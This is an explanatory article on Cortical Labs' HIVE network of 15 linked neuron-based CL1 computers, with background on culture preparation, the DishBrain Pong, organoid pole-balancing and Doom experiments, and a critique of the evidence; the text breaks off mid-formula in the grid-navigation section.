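# HIVE: Cortical Labs' network of 15 biological computers

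## What is a biological computer, and how does a CL1 work?

A biological computer is a machine that uses living cells to process information. Cortical Labs, a company in Melbourne, Australia, sells one called the CL1, which runs on human neurons, the cells that carry electrical signals through the brain. The CL1 keeps a layer of neurons alive on a chip, sends them small electrical pulses and records how they respond. Ordinary software then turns the response into a move in a game or an answer to a question. In October 2026, the company presented HIVE, a system of 15 linked CL1s. *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI* (Thompson, 2026) reported that linking the machines made them more resilient and better at learning tasks. Each CL1 is one unit of the system, and the neurons on its chip are one culture.

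Biological computers attract interest because brains are efficient. *Harnessing Intelligence from Brain Cells In Vitro* (Kagan, Habibollahi et al., 2025) describes brains as the most data-efficient and energy-efficient information processors yet known. A cell culture on a chip is far simpler than a brain, though, and it is not yet known how much of that efficiency carries over.

### From blood or skin to neurons on a chip

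The neurons are grown from a small sample of blood or skin, as Brett Kagan, the company's chief scientific officer, explained in Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*. Laboratory staff turn some of the donor's adult cells into induced pluripotent stem cells, which can keep dividing and can become almost any tissue in the body. They then add chemicals in an order that imitates the development of an embryo. Blocking certain growth signals pushes the stem cells to become neural stem cells, and further chemicals steer these towards a particular type of neuron, depending on dose and timing. Earlier researchers mostly took neurons from embryonic rodents, which meant killing animals for each batch, and the cells typically lived for weeks.

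*Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026), a study by Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute Europe, describes in detail how to prepare a culture. The team grew two kinds of neuron, cortical (from the brain's outer layer) and hippocampal (from a region important for memory), and froze them after 30 and 40 days respectively. On the day of use, they thawed the cells and kept only batches in which more than 90% were alive. They coated a chip with substances that help neurons stick and placed the cells on it in a five-microlitre drop. On some chips, they first added a layer of astrocytes, cells that support neurons. A week after placing the neurons on the chip, they gave the culture a drug for one day to stop any remaining cells from dividing. They began testing the culture 60 days after seeding, once it had matured. A cortical culture therefore takes about three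 months to prepare.

During those months the neurons grow branches and connect to one another at junctions called synapses. When a neuron receives enough input, it fires a brief electrical pulse, or spike, that travels along its branches and may cause its neighbours to fire too. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with use, a property called plasticity that would allow a culture to learn.

The chip under the culture carries an electrode array, a grid of contacts that can both deliver current and record voltage. A CL1 has about 60 usable electrodes. *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues, 2026) gives the number as 60 out of 64, while *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, lists 59. With 200,000 neurons in the culture, there are more than 3,000 for each electrode, so the electrodes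 pick up the activity of the cells around them and give only a coarse picture of the whole. Denser arrays can follow single cells, but according to Kagan and colleagues, they produce data that is hard to process in real time and can usually stimulate at fewer points.

### How many neurons, and why they are not a mini-brain

Published figures for the number of neurons in a unit differ by a factor of four. Tom's Hardware's *Human brain cells set to power two new data centers* gives 200,000. Scientific American gives the same number for a demonstration in which neurons played Doom, but adds that a unit "can house about 800,000". IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) reports 800,000 neurons per unit, or 16 million in total, for a rack of 20 units in Singapore. The host university's announcement of the rack (NUS Medicine, 2026) gives no count. Schottlender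 and colleagues also give about 800,000, but they probably took the figure from the company, since they worked from Dresden with a culture in Melbourne.

*Embodied Neurocomputation* provides the best evidence because it records that the team put 100,000 cortical and 100,000 hippocampal neurons on the chip, 200,000 in total. Zhou and colleagues left out the hippocampal cells for cortical-only cultures and do not state whether they added more cortical ones, so those chips may have started with 100,000 neurons. These counts are from the day of seeding. Some neurons die in the following weeks, and mature neurons do not divide to replace them.

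A unit may be able to hold 800,000 neurons but usually receive 200,000. The larger number may also come from the company's earlier work, since Refractor's *Brain Health* gives it for the 2022 experiment in which neurons played the video game Pong. Both explanations are guesses. Across HIVE's 15 units, the lower figure gives a total of roughly 3 million neurons and the higher figure 12 million.

The cultures that Zhou and colleagues describe are flat layers, without the folds, regions and long-distance wiring of a brain, so "mini-brain" is the wrong word for them. Thompson calls the units "synthetic brains", and NUS Medicine writes of "brain-like organoids". An organoid is a small three-dimensional cluster of tissue that partly follows the development of a real organ. Scientists can grow brain organoids from the same stem cells, and a competing platform, FinalSpark's Neuroplatform, uses them.

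A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 430,000 times as many as a culture of 200,000. The Singapore rack's neurons are divided among 20 separate dishes. IO+ compared their total with the number in a frog's brain, where the neurons form one connected organ. Kagan told Scientific American that the system is not "anything even as complex as an insect".

### One cycle through a CL1

To use a culture for a task, a program has to encode information about the task as electrical pulses and decode the culture's spikes into an answer or an action. For example, Zhou and colleagues used cultures to steer a game character across a small simulated grid towards food.

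The game first produces a number for the direction in which the smell of food is strongest: −1 for left, 0 for straight ahead, and +1 for right or behind. Software converts this number, x, into a rate of pulses between a chosen minimum and maximum. With a minimum of 4 pulses per second and a maximum of 60, which were among the most successful settings, the formula is

rate = 4 + (60 − 4) × (x + 1) / 2

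Food on the left therefore produces 4 pulses per second, food ahead 32, and food on the right 60. A group of electrodes in the middle of the chip delivers these pulses, with every electrode in the group pulsing at the same time.

The pulses cause some neurons to fire, and activity spreads through the culture. The CL1 samples the voltage at its electrodes 25,000 times a second and records the time and electrode of each spike it detects. The program then counts spikes in three areas away from the centre, one for each possible move: forward, turn left and turn right. Some areas are more active than others, so the program compares each count with that area's spontaneous activity before the game began. The area with the highest count relative to its spontaneous activity determines the move.

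The electrodes then give the culture feedback. If the character reached the food or moved to where the smell is stronger, they deliver five regular bursts at 100 pulses per second. If it hit a wall or gained nothing, they deliver random stimulation, with each electrode having a one-in-three chance of being active and pulses coming at irregular intervals. The game then calculates a new smell reading from the character's new position, and the next step begins. This is a closed loop because the culture's output changes its next input. In an open loop, the software sends pulses and records responses, but the responses don't affect what it sends next.

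The loop is slow by computing standards. At one of the preferred settings, encoding lasts two seconds and feedback lasts four, so a full step takes about six seconds.

The use of random pulses to teach neurons draws on the free energy principle, a theory by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, which holds that neural systems tend to reduce unpredictability in what they receive. On this view, a culture that keeps getting random pulses after bad moves will change its activity until the pulses become rarer. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could base feedback on other principles, probably with different results. An improvement in play therefore shows that the feedback works, but doesn't show that the theory is correct.

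The culture is the only living part of this cycle. The game, the encoding, the spike detector, the decoding and the rule for feedback are conventional hardware and software. If a program adjusted itself, the score could improve while the neurons contributed little, so a better score alone would not show that the culture had learned. Zhou and colleagues kept all the software fixed during each trial so that only the culture could adapt.

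Other experiments divide the work between culture and software differently. Schottlender and colleagues used a culture to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They first recorded its responses to known digits and trained a decoder on them, then froze the decoder and switched on the feedback. Their best set-up was right 91.9% of the time before feedback and 95.6% with it. Most of that accuracy therefore came from the trained decoder telling the culture's responses apart, and at most a few percentage points came from the culture adapting to feedback.

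Programmers can also run their code without neurons, on a Cortical Labs simulator that supplies random spikes or replays old recordings. The simulator cannot learn, and its spikes do not respond to stimulation, so it is a useful baseline. If a culture scores no better than the simulator, its neurons have contributed nothing to the task.

Conventional AI programs can learn by trial and error too, which is called reinforcement learning. The comparison program in the Cortical Labs work is a Deep Q-Network, or DQN. It uses an artificial neural network, a set of adjustable numbers in software, to estimate how much reward each possible action will bring. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, sometimes tries a random one, and adjusts its numbers based on the result. A DQN generally needs a lot of practice, so comparisons depend heavily on the interaction budget, which is the number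 of practice steps each learner gets. Zhou and colleagues built a very small DQN, with a single hidden layer of eight artificial neurons.

### The machine around the culture

Neurons outside a body need warmth, the right mix of gases, nutrients and waste removal. In the CL1, a pump moves liquid past the cells, filters clean it, and the machine regulates temperature and gas levels. Cortical Labs says this keeps neurons alive for up to six months. After that, the operator has to replace them, and whatever the culture has learned is lost.

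The CL1 does its computing on board, but keeping its cells alive still takes some manual work. The company describes the unit as self-contained, with built-in life support, recording and computing. In three of the four groups of experiments in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, however, staff changed the liquid by hand every day and used the CL1 as a small incubator; only the fourth relied on the built-in pump. Ware also notes in *World's first computer that combines human brain with silicon now available* that a unit needs suitable laboratory facilities to run properly.

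*CL API* (Hogan, Doherty and colleagues, 2026) describes how the CL1 runs programs that users write in Python, a common programming language. A short command specifies which electrodes to use, the strength of the current and the length of each pulse. A typical pulse is two millionths of an ampere for 200 microseconds in one direction, then the same in the other. The command passes through the machine's Linux operating system to a dedicated chip that handles the timing, and on idle electrodes the pulse starts about 100 microseconds later. This precision matters because changes at synapses can depend on differences of a few milliseconds between spikes. If a user's program falls behind schedule, the machine by default stops it with an error, because irregular timing could be mistaken for a change in the neurons.

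These guarantees cover only the electronics. Hogan and colleagues explicitly exclude "deterministic biological responses" from them. The same pulse, delivered twice to the same culture, can produce different patterns of spikes, and two cultures grown by the same recipe can differ even more.

Most people who want to experiment with neurons have no laboratory to keep them in, so Cortical Labs runs a remote service for them. According to the company's *Cortical Cloud* page, users write code in a web browser and run it on CL1 machines that the company maintains. The Dresden team used this service.

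The machines also fit into standard server racks. According to Kagan, Hogan and colleagues (2026), one rack can generate up to six terabytes of neural data a day, with each unit running its own simulated environment. No nerve fibres connect the cultures in different units, so they can work together only through software that passes signals between them or combines their outputs.

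## What did Cortical Labs announce about HIVE?

Cortical Labs presented HIVE at the first International Conference on Organoid Intelligence, held in Washington, D.C., on 26 and 27 October 2026. HIVE's cultures are not organoids, but the conference covers computing with lab-grown brain cells in general.

The company reported that linked units scored higher than single ones in two tests: recognising symbols and steering a character across a grid. It also reported that the linked cultures seemed to divide the work among themselves without being trained to.

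The fullest account is a Dutch news article, WATTBA's *Vijftien computers met menselijke hersencellen werken samen en presteren beter dan één* (2026). Brett Kagan says there that a culture which performs well today may do worse tomorrow, so a useful system cannot depend on one culture working perfectly every time. He compares HIVE to a brain, which spreads information over specialised areas, and to a beehive, where each bee has its own task. Johnson Zhou, a research software engineer at the company, says that differences between cultures affect the result less when the cultures work together, and that the system keeps the adaptability of living cells while reducing the effect of their unpredictability.

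Zhou's claim could hold even if every culture did the same job, because the others could outweigh one culture's mistakes. But Kagan's comparison with bees implies that the cultures do different jobs, which is harder to show.

It is not clear which of them gave the talk. Their job titles also vary between sources. WATTBA calls Kagan the chief scientist, as Scientific American did, while MATR's *Linking 15 Biological Computers Surpasses Conventional AI Performance* (2026) and Nield (2026), in *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells*, call him the chief executive.

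Much of the coverage draws on Thompson's 27 October article in New Atlas. MATR summarised it, and Andrés (2026) cited it in *Alguien ha conectado quince "minicerebros" neuronales formando una mente colmena*, for the Spanish site Xataka. WATTBA also refers to New Atlas. In early November, *Makers of world's first biological computer combine 15 living computers* (Edwards, 2026) gave the same figures as WATTBA and attributed them to the company. The articles agree, but they all repeat the company's own results, so their agreement confirms only what the company reported. As of early December 2026, Cortical Labs does not appear to have released a paper, conference abstract or written statement about HIVE.

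### The reported results

The table shows the figures that WATTBA and Edwards reported. Both describe the results as preliminary.

| Test | Set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol recognition | Before linking | About 80% correct |
| Symbol recognition | Seven linked units | 99% correct |
| Grid navigation | DQN | About 32% of the maximum score |
| Grid navigation | Best single unit | 40% of the maximum score |
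| Grid navigation | Several units deciding each move together | About 70% of the maximum score |
| Grid navigation | Groups of units, each doing a different part of the task | About 80% of the maximum score |

In the symbol test, linking seven units cut the errors from about 20 in every 100 symbols to one. How good that is depends on how many different symbols the test used, which the company has not made public. Guessing gives 50% accuracy with two symbols but only 10% with ten. Schottlender and colleagues got 95.6% accuracy from a single culture, but with only two symbols. HIVE's starting accuracy of about 80% therefore suggests that its units had a harder task, or that the company used a less effective way of encoding or decoding.

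In the grid test, the specialist groups scored twice as high as the best single unit and two and a half times as high as the DQN. These scores are not success rates. In the earlier single-culture study by Zhou and colleagues, the character gained points for reaching food and lost points for hitting a wall. If HIVE's game used similar rules, a score of 80% does not mean the character reached its target in 80% of attempts.

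The best single unit beat the DQN by 25%, the same margin Zhou and colleagues found for single cultures over five short episodes. The HIVE team may have reused the earlier game and DQN, or the two rounded figures could match by coincidence.

Two scores for HIVE's grid task are in circulation because Cortical Labs tried two ways of using the units. The units scored 70% when they chose each move together, and this is the only figure MATR reports. They scored 80% when the task was divided among groups of units. The public accounts do not describe how it was divided, but one group might, for example, have handled turning and another moving forward.

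The company also reportedly had linked units divide control of the paddle in a game similar to Pong. Neither WATTBA nor Edwards mentions this game, and there is no score to compare with the other tests.

### Did the cultures divide the work themselves?

WATTBA and Edwards report that the division of work emerged once the units were part of a larger network, and Andrés writes that, according to HIVE's creators, nobody programmed it. However, WATTBA and Edwards also say that the researchers divided the task among specialist groups in the grid test. The 80% score is therefore evidence that specialist groups work well, but not that cultures form such groups by themselves. The spontaneous division may have happened inside the groups or in another test, such as the Pong-like game.

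Ordinary differences between cultures could also look like a division of labour. Suppose one culture happens to respond very differently to circles and squares, while another responds differently to squares and triangles. Software trained to read both cultures at once would rely on the first to recognise circles and the second to recognise triangles. The cultures would then appear to have specialised, even though neither had changed.

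To rule this out, the company could keep the decoding fixed, record each culture's responses before and after linking, and compare the linked cultures with unlinked ones that had practised for just as long. If the linked cultures grew more different from one another than the unlinked ones, that would be good evidence that linking had caused them to specialise.

### What is missing from the public accounts

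The number of runs is missing, and it makes a large difference to how far one can trust the results. If the seven units saw 100 symbols and got one wrong, their true accuracy could plausibly lie anywhere between about 94.6% and almost 100%. With 1,000 symbols and ten errors, the range would shrink to between 98.2% and 99.5%. (These are 95% confidence intervals, and they assume that each symbol is an independent test.)

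There is also no information about how much the scores varied. A group score of 70% is a clear improvement if a single unit usually scores between 38% and 42% on the grid, but it may be due to chance if the same unit sometimes scores 10% and sometimes 70%. Kagan argues for HIVE on the grounds that single cultures are inconsistent, so comparing the spread of scores for single units and for groups would test his argument most directly.

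The company has not explained how it chose the units either. There are 6,435 ways to pick seven units out of 15. If the researchers tried many combinations and reported the best one, some of its success would be luck. They could avoid this by choosing the units using one set of symbols and testing them on another.

It is also unclear whether HIVE's software only combines the cultures' outputs or also passes signals between them. To combine outputs, the software could simply decode a move from each culture and choose the most common one, without the cultures directly influencing one another. To pass signals, it would have to turn one culture's spikes into pulses for another. According to WATTBA, the team next wants to study how cells in the linked machines pass signals and feedback to one another, and whether more connections would improve performance. This suggests that some signals already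 travel between cultures, but there is no public description of how. The picture with WATTBA's article shows boxes joined by cables, but it is AI-generated, according to its caption, so it isn't evidence of how the machines are connected.

Cortical Labs has not indicated how it gives feedback when the cultures choose different moves. Suppose four units choose to turn left, three choose to turn right, and turning left brings the character closer to its target. If all seven cultures then receive the regular bursts that follow a good move, the feedback reinforces a wrong choice in three of them. If each culture instead receives feedback on its own choice, the software has to work out what would have happened after a move the character never made. Either method could affect how well the cultures learn.

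None of the published results is explicitly from all 15 units. The symbol test used seven, and accounts of the grid test mention only "several" units and groups of units. The system's performance with all 15 units is therefore unknown.

There are no figures for resilience either. WATTBA reports the team's view that the other cultures carry on if one group stops responding, while Edwards writes only that the system could do so. Software that keeps running when one unit goes silent is easy to write, so a more informative test would be to switch off one unit at a time and measure how far the score falls. If the units specialise, losing one could be more damaging than if they all did the same job, because no other culture would have practised its part.

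### Figures and projects that are easily confused with HIVE

Three numbers sometimes mentioned in connection with HIVE come from the single-culture study by Zhou and colleagues. The team tested 1,296 combinations of settings, often rounded to 1,300, over more than 4,000 hours and found 12 with which cultures consistently learned. Those 12 combinations were ways of stimulating a culture, not separate units or cultures.

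The two projects are easy to confuse because both involve CL1s, a character on a grid and a comparison with a DQN, and Kagan and Zhou worked on the study too. The dates are also close, as the study first appeared in May 2026 and an updated version followed in October, the month of the HIVE announcement (Antipov, 2026). Antipov's article, *Живые нейроны обошли ИИ на 25%. Для победы пришлось перебрать 1296 настроек* ("Living neurons beat AI by 25%..."), is about that study.

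The study used many CL1s at once but did not link them. A server sent the same settings to several units, each culture played its own game, and the team combined the scores afterwards to judge the settings. In HIVE's grid test, by contrast, several cultures contributed to the moves of one character.

Nield covers another similar project, in which a culture steers a robot dog towards a target on a simple map. He quotes Kagan on robots and Zhou on how to communicate with neurons and train them, but quotes neither on HIVE.

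Andrés's description of what the company presented in Washington, a new project for data centres based on human neurons, better fits the rack in Singapore. Stan (2026) reported in *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* that the National University of Singapore, the data-centre company DayOne and Cortical Labs switched on that rack in August, two months before the conference. Units in a rack can each run a separate experiment, whereas those in HIVE work together on one task.

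## Can a single culture of neurons learn a task?

Single cultures can get better at a simple task within minutes, but in the main experiments so far the improvement did not reliably last from one session to the next. The best-known evidence comes from DishBrain, an earlier Cortical Labs system in which neurons moved the paddle in a simplified Pong. The team posted a preprint in 2021 and published the final results in the journal *Neuron* as *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022).

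### How neurons played Pong

The team tested mouse and human neurons. They took the mouse cells from the cortex of embryos and placed about 800,000 on each chip. They grew the human cells from stem cells and used about a million per chip. Each chip had about 26,000 electrodes, far more than a CL1, and the system could read 1,024 of them at a time.

The game had one paddle, which moved up and down, and a ball that bounced off the walls. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position. The choice of electrode showed how high the ball was relative to the paddle. The pulse rate showed how close it was, rising steadily from 4 pulses per second at the far wall to 40 at the paddle.

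Every hundredth of a second, software counted the spikes in two sets of "motor" areas elsewhere on the chip. The paddle moved up if the first set was more active and down if the second was. The software also scaled each count towards a common target, because otherwise a culture with one set much more active than the other would have driven the paddle to one end and kept it there. The system had no trained decoder, so any skill had to come from the neurons.

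When the paddle hit the ball, all eight electrodes pulsed together 100 times a second for a tenth of a second. When the paddle missed, the electrodes delivered stronger pulses at random places and times for four seconds. The stimulation then stopped for four seconds before a new ball set off in a random direction.

### What improved

Kagan and colleagues compared the cultures with three controls: chips with liquid but no cells, cultures that moved the paddle without receiving stimulation, and a simulation in which random noise moved the paddle. They ran 399 sessions of 20 minutes and compared the first five minutes of each with the remaining 15. The main measure was rally length, the average number of hits before a miss.

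Only the cultures that received information and feedback improved. In the last 15 minutes, both mouse and human cultures had longer rallies than every control group, and the human cultures did slightly better than the mouse cultures. The random-noise paddle moved more than any other but scored no better than the other controls, so the cultures did not improve simply by moving the paddle more.

The size of the improvement is harder to judge, because the paper's text gives *t* values (6.15 for the mouse cultures and 10.44 for the human ones), which measure how consistent a change is, not how big. The play was modest, since the team counted anything above three hits in a row as a long rally. The human cultures also had shorter rallies than the empty chips in the first five minutes, so part of their gain was recovery from a poor start, although that alone would not have put them ahead of the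 controls by the end.

The statistics also make the result look more certain than it is. The 138 human sessions came from only 11 cultures, and sessions from the same culture probably resemble one another. The reported p value for these cultures, about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, matches what a test gives when it treats all 138 sessions as independent. The effect appeared in both species, so it is unlikely to be a fluke, but the number of cultures is a better guide to the strength of the evidence than the number of sessions.

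A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback. One group of cultures received the usual stimulation after hits and misses. For another, the team replaced the random pulses with silence and left out the signal for a hit. A third group received no feedback, and after a miss the ball bounced off the back wall and carried on. Only the first group improved significantly over the session, though the cultures with silent feedback outperformed those with none. Information about the ball's position was therefore not enough by itself to produce improvement.

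### Why random pulses might teach neurons

Kagan and colleagues designed the feedback around Friston's free energy principle. The theory starts from a quantity called surprise. If a system's internal model gives an input a probability p, the surprise of that input is −ln p. An input with a probability of 50% has a surprise of about 0.7, and one with a probability of 1% has a surprise of about 4.6. A system cannot usually calculate its surprise directly, so the theory proposes that it reduces a related quantity:

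free energy = surprise + error in the system's estimate of what caused the input

The error is never negative, so free energy is always at least as large as surprise. A system can lower free energy by improving its model, so that the same inputs become easier to predict, or by acting so that it receives more predictable inputs. No model can predict random pulses, so the neurons in DishBrain can lower free energy only by acting, in this case by hitting the ball.

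The team looked for signs of this in the neurons' spikes, using their disorder, or entropy, as a stand-in for average surprise. Entropy was lower during play than at rest and rose after random feedback, as predicted. But it rose even more after silent feedback, which produced less learning. The team suggests that disorder inside a culture need not match the unpredictability of its input, and that silence is also somewhat unpredictable because the next ball starts in a random direction. They call the results supportive but not conclusive.

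A simpler explanation needs no internal model. Certain connections between the sensory and motor areas are active just before a hit. The rapid, regular burst that follows could strengthen them, while the long random stimulation after a miss could disrupt the activity that led to it. Over many rallies, only the patterns that produce hits would survive. The NESS (2022), a sceptics' website, similarly interpreted the result as predictable stimulation reinforcing random firing that happened to go in the right direction. Kagan and colleagues also mention such changes as a possible mechanism behind the free energy account.

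The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because the feedback after a miss was less predictable than the feedback after a hit but also lasted 40 times as long and used twice the voltage. A better test would follow every miss with the same four-second pattern of strong pulses. If cultures learned just as well, unpredictability would not explain their learning.

### Learning or a passing change?

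The paper drew criticism as soon as it appeared. Tara Spires-Jones told the Science Media Centre (2022) that the work was important but that the cultures showed simple circuit responses, not science-fiction intelligence. Some 30 researchers then wrote a letter to *Neuron*, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), in which they described a "widespread negative reaction from the scientific community" alongside the favourable press.

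Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, replied that they had not tried to oversell their work. They defended their use of "intelligence" by pointing out that it fitted many of the 71 or more definitions researchers had already found. They also used "sentience" in a technical sense. They accepted that their introduction had left out earlier studies the critics named, and blamed limited space.

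Before DishBrain, researchers had connected cultures of neurons to a simulated animal and a simulated aircraft, and the culture connected to the aircraft learned to keep it steady, according to the review *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*. This work is relevant to the claim in Science in Public's press release, *Human brain cells in a dish learn to play Pong*, that the DishBrain team had shown "for the first time" that brain cells in a dish could perform goal-directed tasks. Not all the early systems involved learning, however. Some had no defined goal, and others avoided obstacles by following fixed rules, according to the 2008 paper *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior*. DishBrain's contribution was to combine a defined goal with fast feedback and several control groups.

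The result still has support. *From microelectrode arrays to all-optical and multimodal neural interfaces*, a December 2025 review, counts the Pong experiment among the "landmark demonstrations" of goal-directed behaviour in cultures.

Much of the published exchange was about terminology, but the experimental question is whether the cultures learned or their activity merely drifted in a helpful direction while electrodes stimulated them. Electrical equipment can also create the appearance of skill. In pilot tests, the DishBrain software sometimes counted its own pulses as spikes, and the team suspected that this was why even control chips seemed to play well. They changed the software to ignore the motor areas whenever it sent a pulse.

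Some improvement at Pong may not require living cells. *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, by Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues, cites a study in which a hydrogel, a water-rich, nonliving material, got better at the game when researchers connected it to electrodes. A material that changes as current passes through it has a kind of memory, which can be enough to improve its score at Pong.

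A useful control would replay one culture's feedback to a second culture, regardless of what the second culture did. Both would get the same pulses, but only the first could influence them. If only the first improved, the cause would have to be the link between action and feedback. DishBrain's no-feedback condition does not isolate that link, because it changed both the amount of stimulation and the course of the game. Kagan and colleagues recommend testing stimulation that does not depend on the game.

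Another test is to block the synapses with a drug. If the improvement depends on communication between neurons, it should disappear while the drug is active and return when the drug washes out. A third test is to swap the motor areas, so that activity that used to move the paddle up now moves it down. A culture that had learned the task should get worse at first and then adapt.

DishBrain's cultures played over several days but did not reliably improve from one day to the next. Kagan and colleagues write that the cultures appeared to relearn the game in each session. They consider this unsurprising, since cortical neurons are not specialised for long-term memory. This is still short-term learning, but a computer that has to start again every session is much less useful than one that retains what it has learned.

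### An independent test with organoids

Robbins and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Cruz, provide evidence from outside Cortical Labs in a study posted as a preprint in December 2024 and published in *Cell Reports* in 2026. They used organoids grown from mouse stem cells, and the task was to balance a pole on a moving cart, like balancing a ruler on the palm of a hand.

The team first stimulated individual neurons to see which others each one influenced. They then picked two places on the organoid to receive pulses encoding the pole's angle, and two places whose spikes would push the cart left or right. An attempt ended when the pole leaned more than 16 degrees. The organoids practised for 15 minutes and rested for 45.

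The organoid received no feedback while it balanced the pole. After a failed attempt, software delivered a brief training signal to a separate group of neurons if the average of the last five attempts was lower than that of the last 20. In one condition, the software chose these neurons at random. In another, a reinforcement-learning program tracked which pairs of neurons had led to better balancing when stimulated, and favoured those pairs. A third condition had no training signal.

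The preprint covers 16 organoids and more than 125 hours of recording. A 15-minute cycle counted as proficient if its better attempts lasted more than about 20 seconds. The team based this threshold on the top 1% of results from a random controller.

| Training signal | Cycles | Proficient cycles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 131 | 2.3% |
| Random neurons | 68 | 4.4% |
| Neurons chosen by the program, alternating with other conditions | 92 | 22.8% |
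| Neurons chosen by the program in every cycle | 141 | 45.4% |

UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026) reports success rates of 4.5% for random training and 46% for adaptive training, a tenfold difference. The 46% probably comes from the experiments that used adaptive training throughout, because the figures are so close to those in the preprint. The experiments that alternated between conditions are a fairer comparison, and they showed about a fivefold difference. That is still large, but the random result of 4.4% represents only three cycles.

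Random training signals also worked somewhat better than none, which fits the simpler explanation of DishBrain. A disturbance that arrives whenever performance drops can push the network out of a bad pattern without teaching it anything specific.

The Santa Cruz team also tested whether the improvement depended on the neurons. According to Santa Cruz Works' *UC Santa Cruz Trains a Mini "Brain" to Play Cartpole*, they used chemicals that block communication between neurons, and performance recovered after they washed the chemicals out. This result is hard to explain as an electrical artefact, and the chemicals would have no synapses to block in a hydrogel.

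This improvement did not last either, and performance returned to its starting level after the 45-minute rest. Robbins describes the result as short-term learning. David Haussler, a senior member of the team, thinks lasting improvement may require organoids with several brain regions.

Part of the learning in this experiment also took place in software, since the program learned which neurons to stimulate. But the program never moved the cart, so the score could rise only if the organoid began to respond differently to the pole.

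The group has since tried human tissue. UC Santa Cruz (2026) reported that at a public event in June 2026, a human organoid had been playing for about half an hour when an audience volunteer took over the keyboard and struggled to match it. This suggests that the method also works with human cells, but one organoid with no control condition is not enough to tell how well.

### Do cultures learn faster than AI?

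Cortical Labs has also used DishBrain to argue that neurons need less practice than conventional AI. In *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025) compared recordings from DishBrain with three reinforcement-learning programs: a DQN, Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). A2C and PPO directly learn a rule for choosing actions and adjust it according to the results.

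The team compared how much each learner improved with the same amount of practice, a property called sample efficiency. Cultures averaged 69 rallies in a 20-minute session, so the team gave each program 70. They trained 150 copies of each program from different random starting points and averaged the results.

The programs might have had trouble only because a picture of the game contains so much information. The team therefore tried three kinds of input: a 40-by-40-pixel image, the positions of the ball and paddle, and the ball's position alone in a form close to what the cultures received. For the two simpler inputs, they used programs without hidden layers.

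With each of the three inputs, only the cultures increased their rally length significantly between the first five minutes and the last 15. Changing the programs' settings did not change this conclusion. But when the programs received only the ball's position, A2C produced more long rallies than the human cultures in the last 15 minutes.

The result also depends on stopping after 70 rallies. When the team let the programs with image input practise for tens of thousands of rallies, all three overtook the cultures. At 69 rallies per 20 minutes, a culture would need about 48 hours of play to complete 10,000. Kagan and colleagues found in pilot tests that cells did not tolerate sessions longer than an hour and a half, and that skill did not reliably carry over between sessions, so no one knows whether a culture would keep improving with that much practice.

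Another difference is that many of the cultures had played before, while every copy of a program began with no experience. The study drew on 262 game sessions from 24 cultures, or about 11 per culture. The earlier play may have made little difference, since DishBrain's cultures seemed to relearn the game each time, but comparing only first sessions would remove the doubt.

The study supports the narrow claim that cultures improved more than these three programs during very brief practice at simplified Pong. It analyses data from the same system as the 2022 study and comes from many of the same researchers, so it is not an independent replication of the 2022 result.

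### How much of Doom did the neurons play?

In February 2026, Cortical Labs posted a video of human neurons on a CL1 playing Doom, a 1993 shooting game with corridors and enemies. Scientific American wrote that the character wandered about, fired its weapons clumsily and died often. But Doom is much more complicated than Pong. According to Futurism's *This is Your Brain Playing Doom*, Pong had taken the company 18 months with its original hardware and software.

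The harder game is weaker evidence of the neurons' ability than it seems, because this time trained software connected them to the game. Sean Cole, an independent researcher, built the system during a hackathon that Cortical Labs held with Stanford University. An artificial neural network converts the picture and the distances to nearby walls into electrical pulses. A second trained program, the decoder, turns the culture's spikes into actions such as moving or shooting. A PPO program, the same type of learner as in the Pong comparison, adjusts the software according to the rewards in the game.

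The decoder could earn some points without the culture by repeating one behavior, such as constantly turning and shooting. R&D World reported that Cole's published code shows a continuing effort to stop the decoder from beating the game by itself. The code includes settings that replace the decoder's output with zeros or random values, so that others can investigate how much the decoder and the culture each contribute.

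Scientific American reported that the combined system did better than the learning program alone, which suggests that the neurons contributed something, though not necessarily by learning. Such programs have to try unfamiliar actions to improve, and irregular spikes could help by making their behaviour more varied. A culture that didn't change could also help by transforming the input into a form the decoder can use more easily.

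Researchers could tell these possibilities apart by training the same system with a live culture, with random spikes at the same average rate, and with a live culture that receives no feedback. If the live culture beat the random spikes but feedback made no difference, the culture would be processing information without learning from the feedback. Only an advantage that depended on feedback would show that the neurons had learned to play. Until someone reports such a comparison, the Pong and pole-balancing experiments are better evidence of learning than Doom, because the software that turned spikes into movements in those experiments could not itself learn the game.

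## How does a culture learn to steer a character across a grid?

A culture steers the character by firing more than usual in one area of its chip, and it learns if feedback changes which area responds most strongly to each signal. The fullest account is a single-culture study by Zhou and colleagues, a paper for NeurIPS 2026. In the most successful runs, 39% of moves matched the signal in the first short game and 53% in the fifth. Random moves would match 33% of the time.

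Cortical Labs has not said publicly whether HIVE used the same game. WATTBA's *Gekweekte menselijke zenuwcellen op een chip sturen een robothond naar een doel* (2026) calls the study a foundation for HIVE but does not report that the games were identical. HIVE's grid could have been larger or its scoring different, so although the study indicates what one culture can do at this kind of task, its scores are not directly comparable with HIVE's.

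### Turning a pulse rate into a place

Zhou and colleagues describe the set-up as three functions, one inside another:

y = d(b(e(x)))

Here x is the signal from the game, y is the move, e is the encoding and d is the decoding. The function b is whatever the culture does with the pulses, which the team calls the biological transformation. The encoding and decoding stay fixed during a trial, so if the same signal starts to produce a different move, the change should be in b.

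The culture's own state changes from step to step:

state now = g(previous state, previous input)

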